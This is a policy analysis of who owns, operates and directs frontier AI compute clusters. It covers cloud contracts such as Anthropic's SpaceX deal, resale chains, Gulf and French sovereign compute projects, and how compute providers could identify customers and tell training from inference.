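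A customer's promise to spend money with a cloud provider secures the provider's income but doesn't by itself guarantee the customer any chips. The provider must separately promise capacity, and the customer also has to know what priority it has if the provider runs short. Anthropic has warned that its cloud suppliers might put their own needs first, which suggests that its contracts don't fully settle its priority.

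Customers usually can't end their contracts early. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. For about 80% of that, it either could not cancel or had to pay regardless of how little it used.

Suppliers can sometimes get out of a commitment because the capacity doesn't exist yet. By November 2026 Anthropic's commitments of every kind had reached about $895.4 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of this could be terminated or depended on conditions, such as the supplier raising money or finding a building. The cloud company Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money for its part. Another cloud company, Lambda, needs to lease a facility, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends if Lambda can't. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end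 of September 2027, so most of these conditions concern machines it won't use for some time.

### OpenAI with Microsoft and Oracle

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when the companies replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could then buy new capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft gave up this right in October 2025, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Six days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon.

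OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models, which lasts until 2032, is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner. These changes affect where OpenAI can buy computing and sell its models, but not how control is divided inside an Azure data centre. Microsoft still owns the machines there, or rents them from a smaller cloud company, and OpenAI trains on them.

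Oracle supplies OpenAI with computing from a data centre campus in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe built the campus, and a joint venture between Crusoe and outside investors owns the buildings. Oracle rents them on a 15-year lease and fills them with Nvidia accelerators that it buys itself. OpenAI calls Abilene the first site of Stargate, its data centre programme. OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips, but it directs the computing work done there. In July 2025, soon after the first racks arrived, it announced that it was running early training and inference jobs at the site.

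Abilene closely matches the invented site with 100,000 chips, with Oracle as the cloud company and OpenAI as the lab, but Crusoe's staff run the building, so Crusoe and Oracle share custody. If Oracle stopped paying rent, OpenAI could lose the cluster through a dispute it wasn't part of.

### Anthropic with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

The draft prospectus lists Anthropic's commitments of $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, over seven to ten years. It also lists about $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to Broadcom. These add up to $413.7 billion, almost exactly 80% of the $518 billion total, so they are probably the commitments that Anthropic can't cancel. In its public filing in October, Anthropic reported cloud purchases of $475 billion or more, including newer deals with SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear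 it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own and operate the data centres and chips that Anthropic uses to train and run its models. Amazon provides mainly its own Trainium chips and Google its TPUs, while Microsoft's cloud is built mostly on Nvidia GPUs.

Anthropic has written software that assigns its jobs to these different chips across its suppliers. Forlini reports that the software took years of investment and that Anthropic uses it to hold down costs and depend less on any one company. With it, Anthropic can also train a model in one company's data centre and run it for users from another's, and only Anthropic knows where all its jobs run.

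Anthropic's suppliers also invest in it. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure services, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. These investments may give Microsoft and Nvidia some influence over Anthropic as a company, but they are separate from the cloud contract, under which Anthropic chooses its own workloads.

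### The SpaceX agreement

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity at Colossus 1, the SpaceX site near Memphis. It did not disclose the deal's price, length or termination terms. An analyst quoted the next day in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) estimated that the deal would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year.

The real figure was about four times that. On 20 May, while preparing its IPO, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity was being added. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion. The full monthly fee was more than the $818 million that SpaceX's whole AI division had earned in the first quarter. The analyst's estimate was low partly because the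 deal had grown to cover capacity at both Colossus sites, about 325,000 GPUs in all by the time of SpaceX's final prospectus.

The $45 billion was far from certain, since either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. On 28 May Musk described the deal differently on X, as a 180-day lease that either side could then end on 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years". Reuters, which quoted the post, found no six-month lease in the filing. Musk also said that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the machines back if computing became very scarce, and he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

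SpaceX amended its prospectus the following Monday so that either side could give notice only after an initial three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the shortest time the deal could last. Taken literally, though, his post meant 180 days and then 90 more. Counting from the announcement, Anthropic's access could have ended in early November 2026 under the amended prospectus, or at the end of January 2027 under the literal reading.

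The short notice period also helped SpaceX keep the contracts private. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, had asked whether SpaceX should file them, as companies must do with contracts on which their business substantially depends. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX answered that it didn't depend on these contracts, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". Outsiders therefore know the agreements mainly from the two companies' summaries.

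The terms had changed again by October, when Anthropic's prospectus became public. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, compared with up to $84.5 billion in the September draft. The full fee of about $3.1 billion a month should apply from December 2026, when Anthropic expects SpaceX to have delivered all the capacity. The 90-day clause remained, but the earliest date for giving notice moved from about August 2026 to January 2027.

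At that rate Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. Its commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the September draft would together average $25 billion a year if spread over ten years, or $36 billion if spread over seven. These commitments are minimums, and Anthropic may well spend more. Even so, SpaceX is one of Anthropic's largest sources of computing and can end the supply at short notice.

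In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. This helped turn its $974 million second-quarter profit into a $567 million third-quarter operating loss, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic didn't name the seller, but SpaceX reported receiving about $5.03 billion that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

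#### Musk's claim to a right of reclaim

Around the time of the announcement, Musk claimed on X that SpaceX had kept a right "to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models did anything harmful to humanity, Roytburg reported. The announcement contained no such condition, and Roytburg could not establish whether the contract did. The termination terms the companies have since disclosed include only an initial period and 90 days' notice.

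If the right exists, nobody outside the companies knows how the contract defines harm, who decides that it has happened or how quickly SpaceX could act. SpaceX wouldn't normally need such a right, because it can give 90 days' notice without a reason. But neither side can give notice before January, so the right would matter if SpaceX wanted the machines back before then, or in less than 90 days.

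#### Inference at Colossus 1

Tom Brown, who is in charge of compute at Anthropic, said the planned use of the site was inference. The companies' statements at the time fit this. Anthropic expected the extra capacity to let it raise customers' usage limits for Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026), and it raised some of them immediately. It had also been struggling to keep its services running, with availability of about 99.1%, equivalent to almost 80 hours of downtime a year, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* (2026).

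SpaceX had found Colossus 1 awkward for training. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the company ran into network delays when it tried to link the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The site also mixes several generations of Nvidia chips. In a large training run, the chips repeatedly exchange results and wait for the slowest, so slow links and uneven chips waste a lot of time. Inference is affected much less because small groups of chips can answer different users independently.

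Anthropic could still train there by keeping a job within the site and using only chips of the same type. If all 220,000 GPUs performed like H100s, and one job used them at half their peak 16-bit speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven days. Neither company has disclosed a term that limits Anthropic to inference, so Brown's description is evidence of what Anthropic planned in May but doesn't bind it.

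### Two developers at Colossus II

SpaceX had moved its own training to the newer site, Colossus II, before it rented out Colossus 1, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. It was training Grok 5 there when Anthropic's deal grew to cover part of the site. SpaceX thus ran a site that it shared with Anthropic, a competitor in building the most capable models.

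Subtracting the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 from the 325,000 in SpaceX's final prospectus leaves about 105,000 for Anthropic at Colossus II. At the speed assumed above, those would take about 22 days to reach 10^26 operations, and the newer chips at the site are faster than H100s. Anthropic's share would therefore be enough for a frontier training run, whether or not it is used for one.

SpaceX has custody of the whole site and administers the hardware. It chooses the jobs that run on its own machines, and Anthropic chooses those on the machines it rents. Forlini describes the chips behind the deal as SpaceX's, although the financing vehicle set up for xAI may hold title to some of them. The site's total electricity use or number of chips would not show how much computing went into either company's models, because that depends on how the machines are divided, which neither company has published.

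The division could also change. SpaceX warned investors that it needed many more AI chips than it could get. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, under an agreement that runs to June 2029, and could have left or taken fewer chips if SpaceX had failed to deliver 110,000 GPUs by 30 September. Cape Fear Advisors noted that SpaceX could meet that date by building new capacity or by using some that Anthropic's agreement already covered. Neither SpaceX nor Google has said which site houses Google's chips, so Google may be a third developer using Colossus II.

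In July 2026 Anthropic was also in early talks to rent capacity from Meta, another competitor, for about $10 billion over two years and wanted the option to cancel early, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026).

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Custody and technical administration | Direction of the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
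| OpenAI on Azure | Microsoft, or a cloud company it rents from | Microsoft, or the cloud company | OpenAI |
| OpenAI at Abilene | Oracle | Oracle, with Crusoe running the building | OpenAI |
| Anthropic with Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Mostly the cloud companies | Mostly the cloud companies | Anthropic |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| Colossus II | SpaceX, possibly with a financing vehicle | SpaceX | SpaceX and Anthropic, each for its own machines |

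### Resale

A cloud company that can't build capacity fast enough may rent it from another company and resell it to its own customers. In June 2025, press reports said, for example, that CoreWeave would supply Google's cloud business with Nvidia GPUs and Google would sell the capacity to OpenAI.

CoreWeave buys the chips, usually with borrowed money, and installs them in a data centre that it often rents. It keeps the machines running under a contract with Google, which resells the capacity to OpenAI under a separate contract with its own terms and price. OpenAI chooses which jobs to run. If the machines fail, OpenAI complains to Google, which complains to CoreWeave.

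Google has to know that OpenAI is the final user because it bills OpenAI. CoreWeave only has to know that its customer is Google, though it could have learned of OpenAI's role from news reports, and it also supplies OpenAI directly under other contracts. The landlord knows CoreWeave but may not know that Google or OpenAI is involved. OpenAI could use capacity bought from Google without being told whose building it was in.

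Resale also adds companies that can each cut off the developer's access to the cluster, though the developer still directs the workload. OpenAI, for example, could lose access if Google ended its contract, if CoreWeave ended Google's, or if CoreWeave's lender seized the chips.

Microsoft is probably the largest buyer in this market. It accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and in late 2025 it also agreed to rent from Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and IREN. A company that rents machines to Microsoft can't tell from the contract alone whether the machines will serve Microsoft's own products, its researchers or an outside developer such as OpenAI. Microsoft can also move its customers between its own machines and rented ones, so the final user may change while the rental contract stays the same.

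Resale doesn't always hide the developer. Anthropic has its own contracts with Nscale and Lambda, so those two companies know whose work they will support.

### One cluster counted several times

Each company in a resale chain reports its own part of the deal, so adding the reports together counts the same machines more than once. Bajarin (2026), in *AI Server Demand Is Becoming Three Markets*, follows a hypothetical cluster from manufacturer to lab. The manufacturer records a sale, and the smaller cloud company that bought the machines lists them as an asset and its rental contract as future revenue. The large cloud company that rents them reports a lease commitment, and the lab announces a data centre project measured in gigawatts.

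IREN agreed in November 2025 to buy about $5.8 billion of chips and related equipment through Dell, and Microsoft agreed to pay IREN about $9.7 billion to use them for five years. Dell's sale, IREN's expected revenue and Microsoft's commitment add up to about $25.2 billion. If Microsoft resold the capacity to a lab for, say, $11 billion, its own expected revenue and the lab's commitment would bring the total to about $47.2 billion for the same $5.8 billion of equipment.

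Bajarin's remedy is to count hardware by owner, since each server has one owner however many companies rent it. Epoch AI's ownership estimates use the same method. Its separate estimates of how much compute each developer uses cover many of the same chips, so the two sets can't be added together. For example, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 were already in the holdings of Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and OpenAI's other suppliers.

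Counting by owner works only if analysts assign rented machines to the right company. IREN owns the servers that Microsoft rents from it, but an analyst who estimated Microsoft's holdings from the computing it sells to customers would include them. Adding IREN's own figures would then count those servers twice.

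## Sovereign compute deals

In a sovereign compute deal, a government or state-backed company hosts, funds or receives large amounts of AI computing capacity. These deals divide control of a cluster much as ordinary cloud contracts do, but the states involved also have powers that companies lack, such as sending inspectors into data centres on their territory, forbidding their companies to ship chips, and seizing machines.

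Governments use the word "sovereign" for very different projects. In *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks 185 AI projects that combine public money with an explicit national purpose. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed spending. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those name an American one, so about half of the infrastructure and model projects involve an American company.

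### Soil, company and chips

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three levels of compute sovereignty: how much AI computing capacity is on a country's territory, which country the data centres' owners come from, and which country the accelerators' sellers come from. An Amazon data centre in Bahrain with Nvidia chips is on Bahraini soil, but its owner and chip supplier are American.

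They applied these questions to nine public cloud companies that together had about 70% of the world market. Three were American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). For each company, they recorded which accelerators customers could rent in each "cloud region", a group of linked data centres in one area.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, offered accelerators. Twenty-four of those countries had some chips suitable for training, and the other nine had chips suitable only for inference. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27.

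American companies ran 87 of these regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. At least 61 of the American companies' regions were therefore outside the United States. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had regions on their own soil run by their own companies.

Only the United States and China have their own chip suppliers, and American companies supply more than 95% of the accelerators, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. If sovereignty means having a chip supply that no other state can interrupt, even the United States lacks it, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips.

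The counts treat a region with a few hundred old GPUs the same as one with 50,000 new ones. In an earlier census from October 2023, published in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), the same researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, found more regions with GPUs in China (27) than in the United States (22), but eight of the nine regions worldwide that offered H100s were American. They also found three cloud regions in the UAE, none of which offered GPUs. Both censuses leave out private sites such as Colossus.

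Public cloud companies usually both own and operate their regions, so the census doesn't need to separate the two roles, but the Gulf deals separate ownership from operation. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at who operates 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. The researchers could not identify the operators of projects worth another 36%, so the American share may be higher. Their data end in 2024, before the largest Gulf deals.

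### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a campus near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. One gigawatt of it is Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, is building it. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco supplies the networking and security equipment. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and a partner in OpenAI's American Stargate programme, is also taking part, but the partners announced no operating role for it. They also didn't say who would own the chips.

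The UAE capacity is mainly for American companies. DW, the German broadcaster, describes Stargate UAE as a cluster for OpenAI and other American companies. Press reports in May 2025 said the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the country.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, enough for a data centre of about 100 megawatts in each country. Only a "first batch" had reached G42 by July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

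The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, made the site a target. In early March Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain (Soliman 2026, *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*). A month later Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it beside an air base that American forces use. Services from the two Amazon sites in the UAE were still disrupted in September, according to Stan (2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

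Stan relays a Reuters report that planners now want several smaller sites across the country instead of one ten-square-mile campus. They have discussed putting some facilities underground and surrounding others with air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost.

Construction of the first phase continued in the meantime, and Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that its two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts, are now complete. If they fit as many chips per megawatt as the 2025 licences imply, they can hold about 70,000 Blackwells, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100. At half their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. That is ample for a frontier training run, though 200 megawatts is about a tenth of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

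Abu Dhabi may also gain a larger stake in OpenAI. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds were discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Owning OpenAI shares would not give investors any say over jobs on the cluster, but the same state would host the cluster, back its builder and invest in its main user.

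### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft's arrangement is older and gives the American company more control. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud and to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The two companies also signed a security assurance agreement that they had worked out with the U.S. and UAE governments.

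Microsoft has said that it will spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to 2029. Its stake in G42 is a small part of that, and most of the rest goes on its own data centres and their running costs. Microsoft owns and operates the accelerators there and sells access to them and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Microsoft partly owns G42, which is also its customer and, through its subsidiary Khazna, its landlord. In November 2025 the companies announced another 200 megawatts of data centre capacity in Khazna's buildings, due to start opening by the end of 2026.

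Microsoft needed US permission to install its own chips in the UAE. By late 2025 it had licences for the equivalent of about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or roughly 26,000 H100s. Neither Microsoft nor G42 has said publicly how much of that capacity, if any, is reserved for G42, which probably buys what it uses like any other large customer. The machines are in the UAE, but their owner, operator and chip designer are all American.

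### Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025. The state oil company Aramco now holds 49% of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain builds and runs data centres, develops Arabic-language models and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

State money also pays for much of the hardware. On 8 November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund, another state body, agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. About $293 million is for GPUs to fill 25 megawatts of capacity, or roughly 8,000 chips, judging by the power needs of Humain's other orders. The other $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve a gigawatt, 40 times the capacity those GPUs would fill.

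Foreign customers may use more of Humain's capacity than Saudi ones. In October 2026 Humain announced a further 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The expansion includes about 27,000 GPUs, and the first are due by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). A year earlier Humain had agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI.

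Nebius is the first customer for Humain's planned campus in Neom, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius will probably rent the capacity to others, so the final users could be developers who have no contract with Humain.

Humain once spoke of getting 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. It has licences for a small fraction of that, and some Blackwells arrived in December 2025. Finding customers is another difficulty, according to Hancock (2026) in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. The war has also made building in the Gulf more expensive. In Just Security's model, even a six-month delay, slightly higher construction costs and war insurance would make the return on a data centre lower in the UAE than in the United States.

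### Conditions in the American licences

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for advanced chips and can attach conditions to them. The department publicly described the conditions for G42 and Humain only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security reports that licences limited Chinese companies' ability to use the UAE's data centres remotely.

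According to press reports, a licence that allowed Microsoft to ship chips to the UAE in 2024 required the company to keep staff from countries under an American arms embargo, and anyone working for a Chinese organisation, out of the data centre. BIS also approves some foreign data centres in advance, on condition that they accept inspections and report on their customers. Such conditions give a supplier state some influence over data centres outside its territory.

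In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security largely stopped requiring licences to export advanced chips to G42. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies and companies on an approved list can receive these chips without a licence, while everyone else in the country still needs one. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the list includes G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI.

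The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. The Emirati government's exemption doesn't cover companies it owns, so MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, still needs licences. BIS intends to review its applications favourably, however.

Just Security wrote that the change gave G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* disputes such press accounts, stressing that the rule widens the exceptions to the licence requirement but does not abolish it. Just Security is more accurate about G42 itself, because BIS can no longer attach conditions to each shipment to the company. But the exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the list, and bans on certain uses and users remain in force. In November BIS also restricted exports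 to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing remotely to Chinese companies, which restores part of the limit that Just Security thought was lost.

The list weakens one source of American influence. Under the licensing system, BIS could hold up G42's next shipment by processing the license slowly, and it did. To do that now, it would have to remove G42 from the list, which would be a public act against an ally. Saudi Arabia gained no such exemption, so Humain remains subject to the slower licensing system.

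### A French machine for researchers

France has funded Adastra2, an AI section of the national supercomputer Adastra in Montpellier, for its own researchers. It entered service in 2024. GENCI, the state's agency for high-performance computing, owns it, and a public computing centre houses and runs it. Researchers in universities and companies apply for time through a national allocation scheme.

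Adastra2 cost €25 million and has 112 AMD chips, each about as fast as an H100. At half their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would need more than 50 years to perform 10^26 operations. France has more control over Adastra2 than the UAE has over Stargate UAE, but Adastra2 is far too small to train a frontier model.

South Korea has paid for a model instead of a machine. Its science ministry supports a group led by SK Telecom, which bought its own Nvidia H200 chips and trained a Korean-language model on up to 1,536 of them for about 73 days. If the chips ran at half their peak 8-bit speed, the training run used just under 10^25 operations. CNAS lists both projects as sovereign, although both depend on American chip designers.

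| Project | Soil | Owner | Operator | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | UAE | G42 for the buildings; no announced owner for the chips | OpenAI and Oracle | Nvidia |
| Microsoft in the UAE | UAE | Microsoft for the chips; Khazna for some buildings | Microsoft | Nvidia |
| Humain's own capacity | Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | Mostly Nvidia |
| Adastra2 | France | GENCI | A public computing centre | AMD |

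### An American lab on a foreign state's chips

Suppose an American lab trains a frontier model on 50,000 Blackwell chips in a Gulf state. A company controlled by the state's wealth fund owns the chips and the building. An American cloud company operates the cluster under a US export licence, which requires it to screen customers and admit American inspectors. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 19 days at half the chips' peak 16-bit speed.

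Richardson and colleagues explain that international law allows a state to regulate what happens on its territory and to regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. The host state can therefore claim authority over the building and everyone in it, while the United States can claim authority over the lab and the cloud company. Richardson and colleagues caution that such a claim becomes real control only if the state can enforce it or the companies cooperate.

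#### Who can inspect

The host state can send officials into the data center whenever its law allows. Like any custodian, they would see that a very large job was running but not what it was. They could also question the staff and copy the disks, but they would need help from the lab or the cloud company to read any files the lab had encrypted.

American officials could learn more about the run without leaving the United States. They could demand the lab's records, which would include the number of operations and the results of tests on the model. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* notes that an American law, the CLOUD Act, also lets them compel American providers to disclose data under their control, wherever it is stored. But they would need the host's consent to inspect the machines. The licence makes that consent a condition of getting the chips, but the host could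 still turn an inspector away and accept the consequences.

#### Who can cut supply

The host country can cut the electricity the same day. The United States can act just as quickly if it has the legal power to order the cloud company to lock the lab's accounts or to order the lab to stop the training job.

Revoking the export licence would work more slowly. It would block new chips and probably spare parts and American maintenance. The installed machines would keep running, but they would wear out. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, many caused by faulty hardware, in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 chips. A cluster three times as large would soon degrade without replacements, and the host couldn't easily fit Chinese chips into a system built around Nvidia's.

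Either state can therefore stop the training run, but neither can make it continue against the other's wishes. If the host ordered the cloud company to keep the cluster running and Washington ordered it to stop, the company would have to break one country's law, and the host's police could detain its local staff.

#### Who can seize the machines

Only the host state can seize the machines, short of an invasion. The United States could respond by freezing the owner's American assets, a serious threat to Gulf funds with large investments in the country. The host would also lose American support for the chips. But it would still have 50,000 accelerators, and engineers with physical access could erase the servers and install their own software, even if the cloud company had locked them first.

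A lab that kept a recent checkpoint in another country would still have its model after a seizure. The greater danger is that the host might copy the model. Encrypted disks give only partial protection, because ordinary training leaves the model's weights unencrypted in the chips' memory, where a skilled custodian might be able to read them. Hardware that also encrypts data in use makes this harder.

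If the owner became an American company, as BIS expects of G42, the United States could give orders to the owner as well as to the lab and the cloud company. It still couldn't reach the racks without the host's consent, and the host would still control the power supply and the police.

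## What a compute provider can see and stop

The cloud company in the Gulf example could lock the lab's accounts within minutes without knowing what the lab was training. Such a company might still be useful to regulators. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that the law should give compute providers four roles, much as it already makes banks and airlines check on their customers.

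- A securer protects customers' models and data against theft, with guards, access controls and up-to-date firmware.
- A record keeper stores information about who its customers are and how much computing they use.
- A verifier checks what customers declare, including whether a job is training or inference and how large it is.
- An enforcer refuses, limits or withdraws computing when a customer breaks the rules.

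Providers already kept records for billing and fraud detection in 2024, so Heim and colleagues rated record keeping as highly feasible. They thought the larger providers' security would stop opportunistic thieves but not hackers working for a state. They expected providers to be able to verify a customer's identity and the type and size of a large job, but not details such as the training data. A provider could easily close an account, but it couldn't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code.

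The four roles would also apply to companies that train on their own machines, so Google and Meta couldn't avoid them by calling the work internal. But the checks would be less useful in those cases, because Google's cloud staff, for example, would be reporting on Google's own laboratory.

### Knowing the customer

In 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who a customer was before renting out advanced AI chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed copying the rules that make banks identify their clients. Providers would identify customers whose computing use passed a threshold, keep records on them and report any that matched the government's high-risk profiles. The government could then order a provider to refuse them service. Officials would set the threshold as a number of operations and revise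 it as training became more efficient.

A provider that rents out chips knows how much each customer uses and can end access at any time, whereas a seller can't take back an exported chip or control how the buyer uses it.

Frontier developers are now fairly easy to identify because they sign contracts worth billions of dollars. Resale makes this harder. If CoreWeave supplies Google and Google supplies OpenAI, CoreWeave's customer check will identify only Google unless the law requires each reseller to pass on its customer's name.

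### What the records contain

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read several companies' privacy policies to find out what providers collect.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who pays and where users log in |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
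| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | How hard the machines work, and which of them work together |
| Server readings | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | A closer estimate of the operations performed |
| The job itself | Code, data, training settings | Normally not | What the developer is training, and on what |

A compute provider can use network traffic to help distinguish training from serving users. In a training run, thousands of servers exchange data with one another in a regular pattern but send little to the internet, whereas servers that answer users send and receive outside traffic all day.

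But a provider normally can't see what a run is for. Two runs that use the same number of chips for the same number of weeks produce the same bill, even if one trains a chatbot and the other trains a model on the genetic sequences of viruses. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are running, compare the declarations with their own readings, and investigate any mismatch.

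### Bare metal and encryption

The type of service affects how much of this information a provider has. In a managed training service, the provider can log the size of each run. With virtual machines, its hypervisor shows how busy each server is. With bare metal, the provider relies mainly on bills, power meters and network equipment, unless the customer agrees to run a monitoring program. A landlord that rents out only a hall may have little more than electricity meter readings.

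Encryption also limits what a provider can see. If a customer encrypts its files and network traffic, the provider can still measure how much data moves and when, but it can't read the data. Confidential computing, which Nvidia's H100 supports, also encrypts data in use, so even the provider's administrators can't read it. The provider can still see the bill, the power draw and the volume of traffic.

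The same feature can give a provider information it otherwise wouldn't have. Without revealing anything else about a job, the chip can sign a statement about it, for example that the customer ran a certain safety test on its model. In 2024 Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

### Telling training from inference

A chip-hour bill doesn't separate training from inference, but the two use electricity differently. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a training run keeps thousands of accelerators at or near full power for days or months. When many of them pause together, the site's power can fall towards 20–25% of its full level within seconds and recover just as fast. Power use for inference varies randomly.

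*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether providers could use their data to classify jobs reliably. Earlier classifiers, programs that learn to sort jobs from labelled examples, had reached about 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this was good enough, because the researchers testing the classifiers had mostly run the jobs themselves and a mistaken report to a regulator could have serious consequences.

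Three studies published in 2026 report better results. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips produce anyway, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They sampled these once a second across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs as training. The largest machines in the study had eight GPUs, so it provides little direct evidence about a cluster of 100,000.

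Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. Training was easiest to identify while the chip was updating the model's weights. This step is probably limited by memory speed, which would make the power signal quieter. An inspector could own the probe, so the measurement wouldn't depend on software that the operator controls.

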